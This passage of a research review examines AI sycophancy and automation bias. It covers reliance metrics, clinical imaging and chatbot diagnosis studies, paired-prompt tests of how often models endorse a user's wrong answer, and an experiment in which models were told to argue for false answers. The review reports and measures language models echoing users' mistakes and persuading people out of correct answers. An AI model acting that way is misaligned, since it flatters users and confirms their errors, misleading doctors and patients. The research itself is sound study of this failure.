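Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They warn that the same accuracy can come from very different behaviour. In one of their examples, an AI is right 70% of the time and users start at 50% accuracy. One type of explanation raises their accuracy to 60% by making them reject more of the AI's wrong advice. Another also raises it to 60%, but only because users accept 90% of all advice, including every wrong recommendation.

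Schoeffer and colleagues measure quality by where the final accuracy falls between the worst and best results possible for a given AI accuracy and a given rate of following the AI. In the 100-case example, users end up agreeing with the independent adviser in 86 cases, so their final accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 94%. Their actual accuracy of 78% gives a quality score of 0.43. With the copying adviser, they agree in 93 cases, the range is 63% to 77%, and their actual accuracy of 69% again gives 0.43. By this measure too, users seem to handle the two advisers equally well. But they also seem to over-rely far more on the copying adviser, because the same paper defines over-reliance as following an AI more often than it is right, and that excess is 6 percentage points with the independent adviser and 23 with the copying one.

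Schoeffer and colleagues do not require an initial judgment. They argue that in many real decisions people see the AI's recommendation straight away, and that asking for an answer first may make people stick to it. In an experiment they reanalysed, people who had to answer first followed the AI less and were less accurate than people who saw its advice immediately. This is a drawback of the usual method, but it matters less in studies of sycophancy, where the user has already formed a view and told the AI about it. Researchers in these studies also need the initial judgment to tell whether the AI confirmed a mistake or caused it.

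The AI may influence even a recorded initial judgment. Von Felten and colleagues noticed that repeated use of their system could affect the answers participants gave before seeing its next piece of advice. If people pick up an AI's tendencies over a long experiment, some of their later "initial" mistakes may have come from the AI.

*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes eight *reliance patterns*, one for every combination of right and wrong in the initial judgment, the advice and the final decision. When all three are wrong, the pattern is called "detrimental reliance". The name is misleading if the user would have made the same mistake without the AI, but the scheme at least includes this case.

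In their 2026 paper, Campagner and colleagues turn the patterns into a set of measures and apply them to four medical studies with more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's advice 79% of the time, but they changed their minds in only 8% of cases, so most of the agreement existed before they saw the advice. The researchers also report an *error rate in agreement*, the share of matching final decisions that were wrong. It averaged 12% and ranged from 4% for spinal X-rays to 27% for heart tracings. In the 100-case example, it would be 16% with the independent adviser and 29% with the copying one, so it reflects the effect of sycophancy. But it doesn't separate mistakes that the AI confirmed from mistakes that people made by switching to its advice.

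Campagner and colleagues also use changes in confidence to judge whether advice had an effect when users kept their original answers. They count reliance as appropriate if a user who was right becomes more confident after the AI agrees, or if a user who was wrong becomes less confident after the AI makes the same mistake. This measure detects effects that the other scores miss, but it can overrate an adviser that always repeats the user's answer. If every user became more confident on hearing agreement, such an adviser would score 60% in the example, although its agreement gave them no reason for more confidence.

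### The AI's accuracy with and without the user's answer

Most of these methods treat the AI's accuracy as fixed. In Guo and colleagues' model, for instance, the AI's recommendation depends on the case and not on what the human thinks. This assumption holds for a skin-lesion classifier that sees only the image, but a chatbot that reads the user's opinion has one accuracy with that opinion in the prompt and another without it. The copying adviser in the example is right 70% of the time with the opinion and 80% of the time without it.

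Using only one of these figures can mislead. A chatbot that always copied specialists who were right 95% of the time would appear 95% accurate in the records of their conversations, even if it knew nothing about the subject. Using only the copying adviser's standalone score of 80% would lead to a contradiction. If 80% of the advice had been right and users had followed 93% of it, at least 73% of their final answers would have to be right, but only 69% are in the example.

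Testing the adviser on the same cases with and without the user's answer also shows how many false confirmations are sycophantic. In the example, the copying adviser endorses 24 of the user's mistakes. It would have made 8 of them without seeing the user's answer, so those are coinciding errors. It would have answered the other 16 cases correctly, so those are sycophantic confirmations. Because a chatbot may give different answers to the same question, the researcher should ask each question several times under both conditions and compare how often the mistake appears.

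### What a study should report

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have not settled on a common set of measures. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, but only about 5 compared it with accuracy when people had no advice. Nearly all the experiments asked for an initial judgment, so most of the data for a fuller account already exists. They also note that researchers have developed these measures mainly for tasks with a fixed right answer, and much less for the open-ended replies of generative AI. Their recommendations include a common framework for cases where the initial judgment and the advice "differ in correctness", but this would still leave out false confirmation.

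At a minimum, a study of AI advice that starts from a human judgment should report:

- **All four combinations of right and wrong.** For each combination of initial judgment and advice, readers need the number of cases and how many ended right. They can then work out the reliance scores, the correction rate and the share of right answers spoiled for themselves. If there are more than two possible answers, the study should separate cases where the user and the AI made the same mistake from cases where they made different ones.
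- **The AI's accuracy with and without the user's judgment in the prompt,** measured on the same cases. If the AI never sees the user's judgment, one figure is enough.
- **The final accuracy of a no-AI control** whose members get the same time and the same chance to revise their answers.
- **For numerical estimates, the average error before and after advice,** along with the number of cases in which the advice matched the first estimate and the weight of advice was therefore undefined.

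## Automation bias and confirmation of the user's own error compared

A person and an AI can end up sharing a wrong answer because the AI repeated the person's mistake or because the person adopted the AI's. *Automation bias* is the usual explanation for the second case. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as people's propensity "to favor suggestions from automated decision-making systems". Researchers have studied automation bias for much longer than sycophancy, and much of the evidence that AI advice can harm decisions is about automation bias.

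### Errors of commission and omission

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine. The bias takes two forms. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated warning reports a fire. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot does not notice the plane losing altitude because no alarm sounds.

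*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* uses the terms differently, applying "omission" to a physician who rejects a correct diagnosis because they trust the AI. Most researchers would call this an error of commission.

### How the two failures differ

In the earlier example of the patient with a blood clot in the lungs, two kinds of error can lead to antibiotics and no scan. If the doctor suspects a clot but switches to pneumonia because the assistant wrongly suggests it, that is an error of commission. If the doctor says they suspect pneumonia and the assistant agrees only for that reason, that is sycophantic confirmation.

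| | Automation bias | Sycophantic confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the error starts** | In the machine's output | In the user's initial judgment, which the model repeats |
| **What the user would have done alone** | Decided correctly | Made the same mistake, unless a further check caught it |
| **How it shows in the data** | A switch from right to wrong | No switch, because the answer is wrong before and after |
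| **What helps** | More scepticism of the machine | Advice that is independent of the user |

Researchers can't see a person switch answers if the advice comes before the person's own answer, or if the machine's mistake is failing to give an alert. In those cases, they have to compare people's decisions with and without the machine.

Automation bias and confirmation of the user's own error need different remedies, because only in the first case does the user already have a correct answer. A doctor who distrusts a wrong suggestion can fall back on their own correct diagnosis. If the AI has instead agreed with the doctor's mistake, scepticism may lead the doctor to order a scan or ask a colleague, but the doctor does not yet have a better answer.

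In an interview with the RSNA, a radiologists' society, Dratsch suggested reducing automation bias by showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Teaching could also help against sycophancy if users learned that a chatbot's answer can depend on what they have told it. Showing a probability could make the problem worse if the user's opinion had raised that probability.

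### Wrong suggestions in medical imaging

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had set them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

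Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These figures do not measure how often AI misleads radiologists in practice. Sánchez notes that the simulated system made far more errors than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment also compared readings made with right suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Some radiologists who agreed with a wrong suggestion might also have chosen the same rating without it.

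*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) recorded unaided answers from 94 student and qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Participants judged whether images of arms and hands showed an abnormality, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced an AI, and then saw its verdict. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback raised average accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right, but accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5% when it was wrong. The fall was 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers.

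There were only two possible answers, so anyone who was initially wrong about an examination that the AI misjudged had already made the same mistake as the AI. About 38% of answers were wrong before the feedback and about 43% afterwards, so most of the final errors that matched the AI's were probably false confirmations. The comparison is rough because participants first answered for each image and later for the whole examination, and because the averages don't show how many answers changed in each direction. Researchers have counted false confirmations directly among pathologists.

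*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

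Sánchez reviews a 2026 eye-tracking study that provides evidence on errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with AI. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, published by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

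An error of omission resembles false confirmation in one respect, because a reader who glances at a scan and sees nothing may take the absence of a prompt as agreement and move on. But whether the system shows a prompt does not depend on what the reader thinks, and most of these readers would have found the cancer without the system.

### From rating an image to choosing a treatment

Wrong advice can affect what doctors do more than how they classify what they see. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either appropriate or deliberately wrong. The trainees assigned a BI-RADS rating and chose a next step, such as a biopsy or another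 scan in a few months.

When the estimate was wrong, the accuracy of the trainees' chosen next step fell from 84.0% to 67.3%. The accuracy of their ratings fell less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, and that drop could be due to chance. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees who classify a lesion correctly may still be swayed when they decide what to do about it.

The less experienced half of the group suffered nearly all of the harm. Their accuracy on next steps dropped from 77.3% to 45.3%, while advanced trainees' accuracy dropped only from 90.7% to 89.3%. In cancer cases, the less experienced trainees chose the right next step 92% of the time when the estimate was appropriate and 48% when it was wrong.

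Dusunceli Atman and colleagues counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This probably overstates the bias, because nobody judged the cases without AI. Even when the AI's estimate was appropriate, the less experienced trainees gave the right BI-RADS rating in only 44% of cancer cases, so they might have made some of the matching errors without the AI.

### Wrong diagnoses from a chatbot

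Chatbots usually explain their answers, and Sánchez suggests that fluent, assured language could make automation bias more likely, although none of the studies in the review tested this directly. Doctors follow wrong advice from chatbots even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

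The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional sources. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the work. The scoring plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

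Physicians with the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The physician's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If performance on those cases was unaffected, the adjusted loss in score on the other three was about 28 points.

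The researchers planted the errors, so the trial tested automation bias, not sycophancy. Both groups had AI advice, so the result does not show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none. The trial also had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the harm without preventing it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a prompt to scrutinise the advice could help.

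### Conversations with an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people learn to ignore an assistant after it has misled them a few times. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered those five again.

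The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

In the first two experiments, the final question was one the participant had little confidence about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the model had to persuade them to abandon a correct answer. The table shows how often it succeeded in the final conversation.

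| Final question | Feedback | Model always right before | Model right half the time before | Model always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Low confidence | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| High confidence, initially right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| High confidence, initially right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People who received feedback relied much less on a model that had misled them. Without feedback, the model's influence did not fall even after four wrong answers in a row. The difference between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people preferred the worse adviser.

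The rates are high partly because the model's messages were meant to persuade, and participants earned nothing for being right. A message stating the same wrong answer without an argument was much less effective. In the third experiment, when participants had feedback, it changed 25% of answers after a run of correct messages and 6% after a run of wrong ones. When they had no feedback, it changed 19% and 16%.

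These rates all concern cases where the model and the participant disagreed. The experiments also included false confirmations, because the model agreed with the participant in two of the first four conversations. A model that was always wrong could agree only with wrong answers, so it confirmed a mistake in both of those conversations. These confirmations were not sycophantic, because the model's position was assigned by the researchers and not influenced by the participant.

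Jones and colleagues do not report separately what happened when the model agreed with a wrong answer. For the early conversations of the third experiment, they report only that participants' confidence in the shared answer fell by an average of 8 points when the model agreed, with right and wrong answers combined. This is weak evidence that agreement fails to reassure people, because participants began these questions about 87% sure and had more room to lose confidence than to gain it. The data are public, so the wrong answers could be analysed separately.

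The transcripts show that users test a wrong claim harder when they dispute it. Language models instructed to defend a wrong answer gave it up in 11.0% of conversations with people who initially disagreed, but in only 2.6% with people who already agreed. Someone who shares the model's mistake has less reason to ask questions that might expose it.

### How trust gives agreement its weight

Automation bias and sycophantic confirmation can reinforce each other. An assistant's agreement may make users much more confident and stop them from checking if they trust the assistant, but it should do neither if they think little of it.

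Jones and colleagues found that people trust language models even before the models have a track record. In their fourth experiment, language models changed people's answers in 83% of first conversations in which they disagreed, compared with 50% for human advisers. Later feedback about errors reduced the models' influence, but a good record raised it only modestly.

People defer to human experts as well as to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. An assistant's agreement may therefore reassure a doctor much as a colleague's would, even though the colleague may have formed an opinion independently.

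Sycophancy may also increase trust. Jones and colleagues cite work by Pescetelli and Yeung, who found that people who got no feedback on their answers came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement is a reasonable way to judge an independent adviser if one's own answers are usually right, but it fails when the adviser copies those answers.

In the running example of 100 questions, an independent adviser agrees with the user 56 times, one that copies the user's answer half the time agrees 78 times, and one that always copies agrees 100 times. A user who judged the advisers by agreement would rank them in exactly the wrong order. That user might then be more likely to follow a copying adviser when it introduced a mistake of its own, although Jones and colleagues did not test this.

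A single reply can both confirm a user's error and lead to automation bias. Suppose the doctor who suspects pneumonia still plans to order a scan to rule out a clot. The assistant agrees with the diagnosis because the doctor suggested it, and adds that a scan is unnecessary. If the doctor then cancels the scan, the doctor made the wrong diagnosis independently but followed the assistant's advice in not checking it. A record of diagnoses alone would miss the assistant's effect, because the diagnosis stayed the same.

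### Experts who resist correction

Experts sometimes reject advice from machines that would have helped. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this tendency "algorithmic aversion" and treats it as the opposite of automation bias. In the skin-lesion study described earlier, physicians who started with a wrong diagnosis kept it in 45% of the cases in which the AI was right.

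A randomized trial that Sánchez reviews may be another example. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians might have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impressions or might have prompted the model poorly, but the trial tested neither explanation.

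Resisting AI advice is useful when people reject wrong advice and still accept correct advice. In the breast-imaging simulation, advanced trainees gave appropriate risk estimates a median confidence rating of 5 out of 5 and wrong ones a 1. Less experienced trainees gave median ratings of 4 and 3, respectively. But Dusunceli Atman and colleagues caution that experience is not a complete safeguard, citing evidence that senior clinicians may dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with an opinion they already hold.

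The students and members of the public in Jones and colleagues' experiments showed little of this stubbornness. The researchers estimate that a language model could correct 83% of people who were 50% confident in a wrong answer, and 77% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence made a bigger difference when people were right. The model could talk 82% of people out of a right answer if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% if they were 90% confident. People's ratings of their own expertise did not predict whether they resisted persuasion.

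The more an expert resists contradiction, the less sycophancy can reduce their accuracy. In the running example, an adviser that always repeats the user's answer lowers accuracy by 20 points, compared with an independent adviser, if the user would always have accepted contradiction. The loss is only 6 points if the user switches in 30% of disagreements, whether or not the advice is right. Making the advice independent does this second user little good unless they also become more willing to accept a justified correction.

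## Tests of how often models endorse a wrong answer the user has stated

In the accuracy formula, *s* is the probability that an adviser repeats the user's answer. To estimate it, researchers ask a model the same question twice in separate conversations. The first prompt is neutral, and the second adds a wrong answer, such as "I think the correct answer is B". They count how often the model answers correctly in the first conversation but gives the user's wrong answer in the second.

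### The paired-prompt test

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Researchers then add a user's wrong answer to each of those 80 questions, and the model endorses it 16 times, a raw copying rate of 20%. Some of these changes may be due to chance. If the model also switches to the other two wrong options 4 times in total, chance alone would account for about 2 of the 16 endorsements. The remaining 14 give a corrected rate of 17.5%.

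Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, ran this test on medical exam questions, suggesting each wrong option in turn. They repeated it with a user who claimed to be a medical expert. The table shows how often the models copied the suggested answer, corrected for chance.

| Model | User states a wrong answer | User also claims to be an expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 0% | 5% |
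| GPT-4o | 3% | 6% |
| Kimi K2 | 3% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10% | 31% |

The true rates may be somewhat higher. The published correction divides the stray changes by the number of changed answers instead of the number of questions, so it would give 10% rather than 17.5% in the example above. The paper's text also gives GPT-5.2's rate with an expert as 5% or less, but the model's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, which fits the 17% figure better.

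The models were much more resilient when Christophe and colleagues moved the claim of expertise from the user's message to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

### Why a test also needs right answers

A test that attaches only wrong answers to questions can give two models the same score even if one is a much better adviser. For example, two models could each accept 20% of wrong suggestions but differ when researchers attach the right answer to questions each model had got wrong. If the first model accepts 20% of these correct suggestions and the second accepts 80%, the second is the better adviser, because the first accepts right and wrong suggestions at the same rate.

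*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the term *regressive sycophancy* for changes from right to wrong answers under pressure from a user, and *progressive sycophancy* for changes from wrong to right. The second term can mislead, because a model that changes a wrong answer may have worked out the right one itself.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether models give up right or wrong answers more often when a user disagrees. Models traced a short arithmetic program and said whether a number ended above or below a threshold. A scripted user then stated the opposite answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its right ones, mostly by redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. In one example, Haiku said it was recalculating, but showed no working and switched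 to the wrong answer.

A model may also follow an answer because it appears in the prompt, whoever it comes from. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models often shift towards a stated answer whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's belief. When an apparently reliable source contradicts the user in the same prompt, they side with the source more often. To isolate deference to the user, a test therefore needs another prompt that attributes the same answer to someone else. The result for a mistaken user is the same in both cases, though, because the model repeats their mistake.

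### Diagnoses and treatment advice

Models can copy a user's wrong answer far more often on difficult cases. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave five chatbots 200 cases involving the mouth, jaw and face, half of them with images. They presented each case to each chatbot in three fresh sessions, once with neutral wording, once with a hint that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible wrong diagnosis, and once with a statement that a specialist radiologist had judged the finding consistent with that diagnosis.

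| Model | Accuracy with neutral prompt | Accuracy with specialist's wrong diagnosis | Right answers lost to the hint | Right answers lost to the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5% | 28.5% | 25.8% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 32.5% | 19.4% | 51.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 39.5% | 14.3% | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 33.0% | 27.5% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 44.0% | 12.3% | 28.3% |

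The last two columns count only changes to the suggested diagnosis. When a chatbot was already wrong on the neutral prompt, it gave the suggested diagnosis in 14% to 44% of cases with the hint and 37% to 66% with the specialist. These cases don't lower accuracy, but they can still matter to a doctor, because a chatbot that makes a different mistake from the doctor's may prompt a second look, while one that repeats the doctor's mistake gives false confirmation.

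With the specialist's wrong diagnosis in the prompt, only 36% of the chatbots' answers were right, but their average stated confidence was still 77%. Their confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it would not have helped the doctor spot the errors.

Geduk and colleagues ran the test in Turkish in March 2026, with the chatbots' extended reasoning modes switched off, and asked each question only once. They attributed the wrong diagnosis to people other than the user and never suggested a correct one. The results show that the chatbots readily accepted a wrong diagnosis, but not whether they would have accepted a correct one as readily.

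Patients may convey a preference without naming an answer. Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects AI advice in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*. They used 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysms, for which both surgery and watchful waiting carry risks. They described each case in a clinician's voice, in a patient's neutral voice, and in the voice of a patient anxious either about treatment or about going without it. They then compared the advice of ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro with the decisions of a hospital's specialist team.

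The models' recommendations did not consistently shift towards what patients wanted to hear. Gemini recommended treatment to 21 neutral patients, 24 who feared treatment and 20 who feared going without it, the reverse of what sycophancy would predict. ChatGPT's figures were 29, 29 and 32. Claude's results fit the prediction better when patients feared treatment. It recommended treatment in 15 cases instead of 24, mostly because it more often recommended neither for nor against it. Across the three models, anxiety moved 10 recommendations towards the specialists' decision and 18 away from it, a difference that could be due to chance.

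*When Helpfulness Backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models would carry out a request based on a false premise. The request was to argue that a brand-name drug was unsafe and that patients should switch to its generic equivalent, which is the same drug. The models could match the two names almost perfectly. But GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied 50 times out of 50, according to the newsletter post *three frontier models were asked*, and adding two sentences to the prompt fixed most of the problem. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It does show that a model can argue for a false claim on request even when it has the information to identify the claim as false.

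### Financial and probability questions

Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, gave eight models questions about company filings. A scripted user then rejected each answer and proposed a wrong one. On one of the two question sets, average accuracy fell from about 84% to 71%. GPT-5.2 stayed at 87%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87% to 45%.

Background information about the user lowered accuracy more. The researchers added profiles to the prompt that described each user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour and pointed away from the right answer. Average accuracy fell to about 40%, while neutral background text had almost no effect. The models acknowledged the profile's influence in only 23% to 49% of answers. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations might therefore confirm an investor's mistaken view even if the investor's question doesn't mention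 it.

A careful reader can find the answers to these questions in the documents, which is not true of a forecast. Probability exercises are a little closer to forecasting. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong answers to such exercises with different kinds of justification, including flawed solutions that another model had produced. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers on the plain exercises but became highly vulnerable when given these flawed solutions. Prompting models to reason step by step gave no clear protection.

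### Stating an answer first, or pushing back later

A user can state a wrong answer in the first message or insist on it after the model has given the right one. If the model endorses the wrong answer in the first case, the user may never see the correct one. In the second case, the user has seen the correct answer before the model withdraws it. Only tests of the second case also measure how a model responds to being contradicted.

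Users can change many of a model's answers by expressing doubt, even without proposing an alternative. In the study of simulated patients by Manoranjan and colleagues, a patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a disease changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most patients who insisted on a particular one. When patients proposed a close alternative to the right diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to one the patient had not suggested.

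Huang and Zhang compared the two kinds of pressure on 240 moral questions, such as whether a described action was wrong. After each model answered, a scripted user either stated the opposite opinion or mildly challenged the answer without stating an opinion. The figures below show how many more answers changed under pressure than when the user added nothing.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only questions the answer |
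|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38 points | 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 points | 4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 points | 15 points |

Across ten models, the two rankings were almost unrelated, so a model with a low rate on one kind of test does not necessarily have a low rate on the other.

Question difficulty also matters. On ten questions where Claude Sonnet 5's own answers varied between attempts, a stated opinion changed 92 points more answers. People often consult an assistant about unclear cases, so an average over mostly easy questions may understate how often the assistant gives way to users. However, *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026) found that ten models gave way more readily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnoses, though the two sets of questions also differed in format.

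Models endorse a wrong answer more often when the user repeats it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found higher endorsement rates after several rounds of wrong opinions than after one, in all three models it examined. But most of the effect seems to come from the first objection. Manoranjan and colleagues let patients push back three times, and most of the changes came after the first.

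### Whether rates have fallen

Reported sycophancy is much lower in a test of newer models than in an earlier one, but the two tests measured different things. *SycEval*, by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on medical and mathematical questions and reported sycophancy in 58% of cases. That figure includes cases in which a model corrected a wrong answer under pressure. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* found sycophancy in 7.1% of responses from five newer models, ranging from 2.4% for the best model to 15.3% for the worst, in a test that always began with a correct treatment recommendation.

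Comparisons within a single test are more informative, but their results are mixed. In Lopez and colleagues' study of clinicians' notes, GPT-4o lost far more correct diagnoses than some newer models did. But in Christophe and colleagues' exam test, the newer GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o when a user stated a wrong answer, and worse when the user claimed to be an expert. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Huang and Zhang's results support that claim when users only question an answer, but Sonnet 5 was much more easily swayed by a stated opinion. Claude Opus 5 was not swayed by either kind of pressure on the moral questions.

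The best current models seem to reject absurd suggestions. When patients in the study by Manoranjan and colleagues claimed to have an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations. Gemma 3 27B, an older open-weight model, adopted it in 50%. But both newer models adopted a close alternative more than 10% of the time.

No developer's models are consistently the most resistant. Gemini models were the most resistant in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, but in Geduk and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 lost the most accuracy when the prompt cited a specialist. The effect of a user's status also varies. Claims of expertise made models more compliant in several of these tests, but the persona study found the highest rate, 19.3%, when the user was a medical student.

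### Scripted users and real ones

The rates in these tests probably overstate how often ordinary conversations end with a model endorsing a mistake. Most of the tests supply only wrong answers, while real users are often right. Simulated patients who repeat the same wrong belief three times are also probably more insistent than most real patients, who may raise a worry once and accept the answer.

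Models may accept real mistakes more often than scripted ones. People are more likely to confuse two similar diseases than to claim an invented or unrelated one, and in the simulated consultations, models adopted wrong diagnoses 32.1% of the time when they were close to the correct one, compared with 23.2% overall.

These tests also measure only the model's reply, not what the user then decides. A doctor may notice the right diagnosis in second place on the model's list even if their own wrong one is first, or may ignore a model that contradicts them, as physicians in the skin-lesion study often did. Only studies of people making decisions can show how often they keep a mistake that the model confirmed and better advice would have corrected.

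## Studies of clinicians whose errors happened to match the AI's

Studies of coinciding errors, in which the AI never saw the clinician's judgment, show how people react to agreement that owes nothing to sycophancy.

The usual worry is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out and accept information that fits what one already believes and to discount the rest. It is hard to prove from this kind of study because researchers do not randomly assign whether the clinician and the AI agree. The cases where they agree may differ from the others in ways that also affect the final answer, such as how clear the image is.

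### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Before a laboratory runs a genetic test on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are cancerous. If the percentage is too low, the test may miss a mutation. Pathologists usually do this by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, gave this task to 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each participant estimated the percentage in 20 images without AI help, then estimated the same images again two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. The AI was a real model, highly accurate on about half of the images and badly wrong on some of the others. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred when most of the time had gone.

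The researchers counted an estimate as wrong if it was more than five percentage points from the true value. For cases in which a participant's first and final estimates were both wrong, they calculated how much the first estimate and the AI's prediction each contributed to the final estimate. They called a prediction close if it was within 15 points of the first estimate. The close cases also had to be false confirmations, in which the first estimate and the AI's prediction were both too high or both too low.

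| | AI close to the first estimate | AI far from the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of cases** | 78 | 139 |
| **Weight on the AI's prediction** | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| **Weight on the first estimate** | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| **Average confidence (1 to 5)** | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The weights come from a regression, so they don't have to add up to 1. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced experts more when it made the same mistake they did, and that its agreement made them more confident.

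The researchers had expected time pressure to make this worse, but it weakened the link between how close the advice was to a participant's first estimate and how close the final answer was to the advice. Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer). The researchers suggest that hurried participants followed the AI whether or not it agreed with them, so that automation bias partly replaced confirmation bias.

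### Why the pathology result is uncertain

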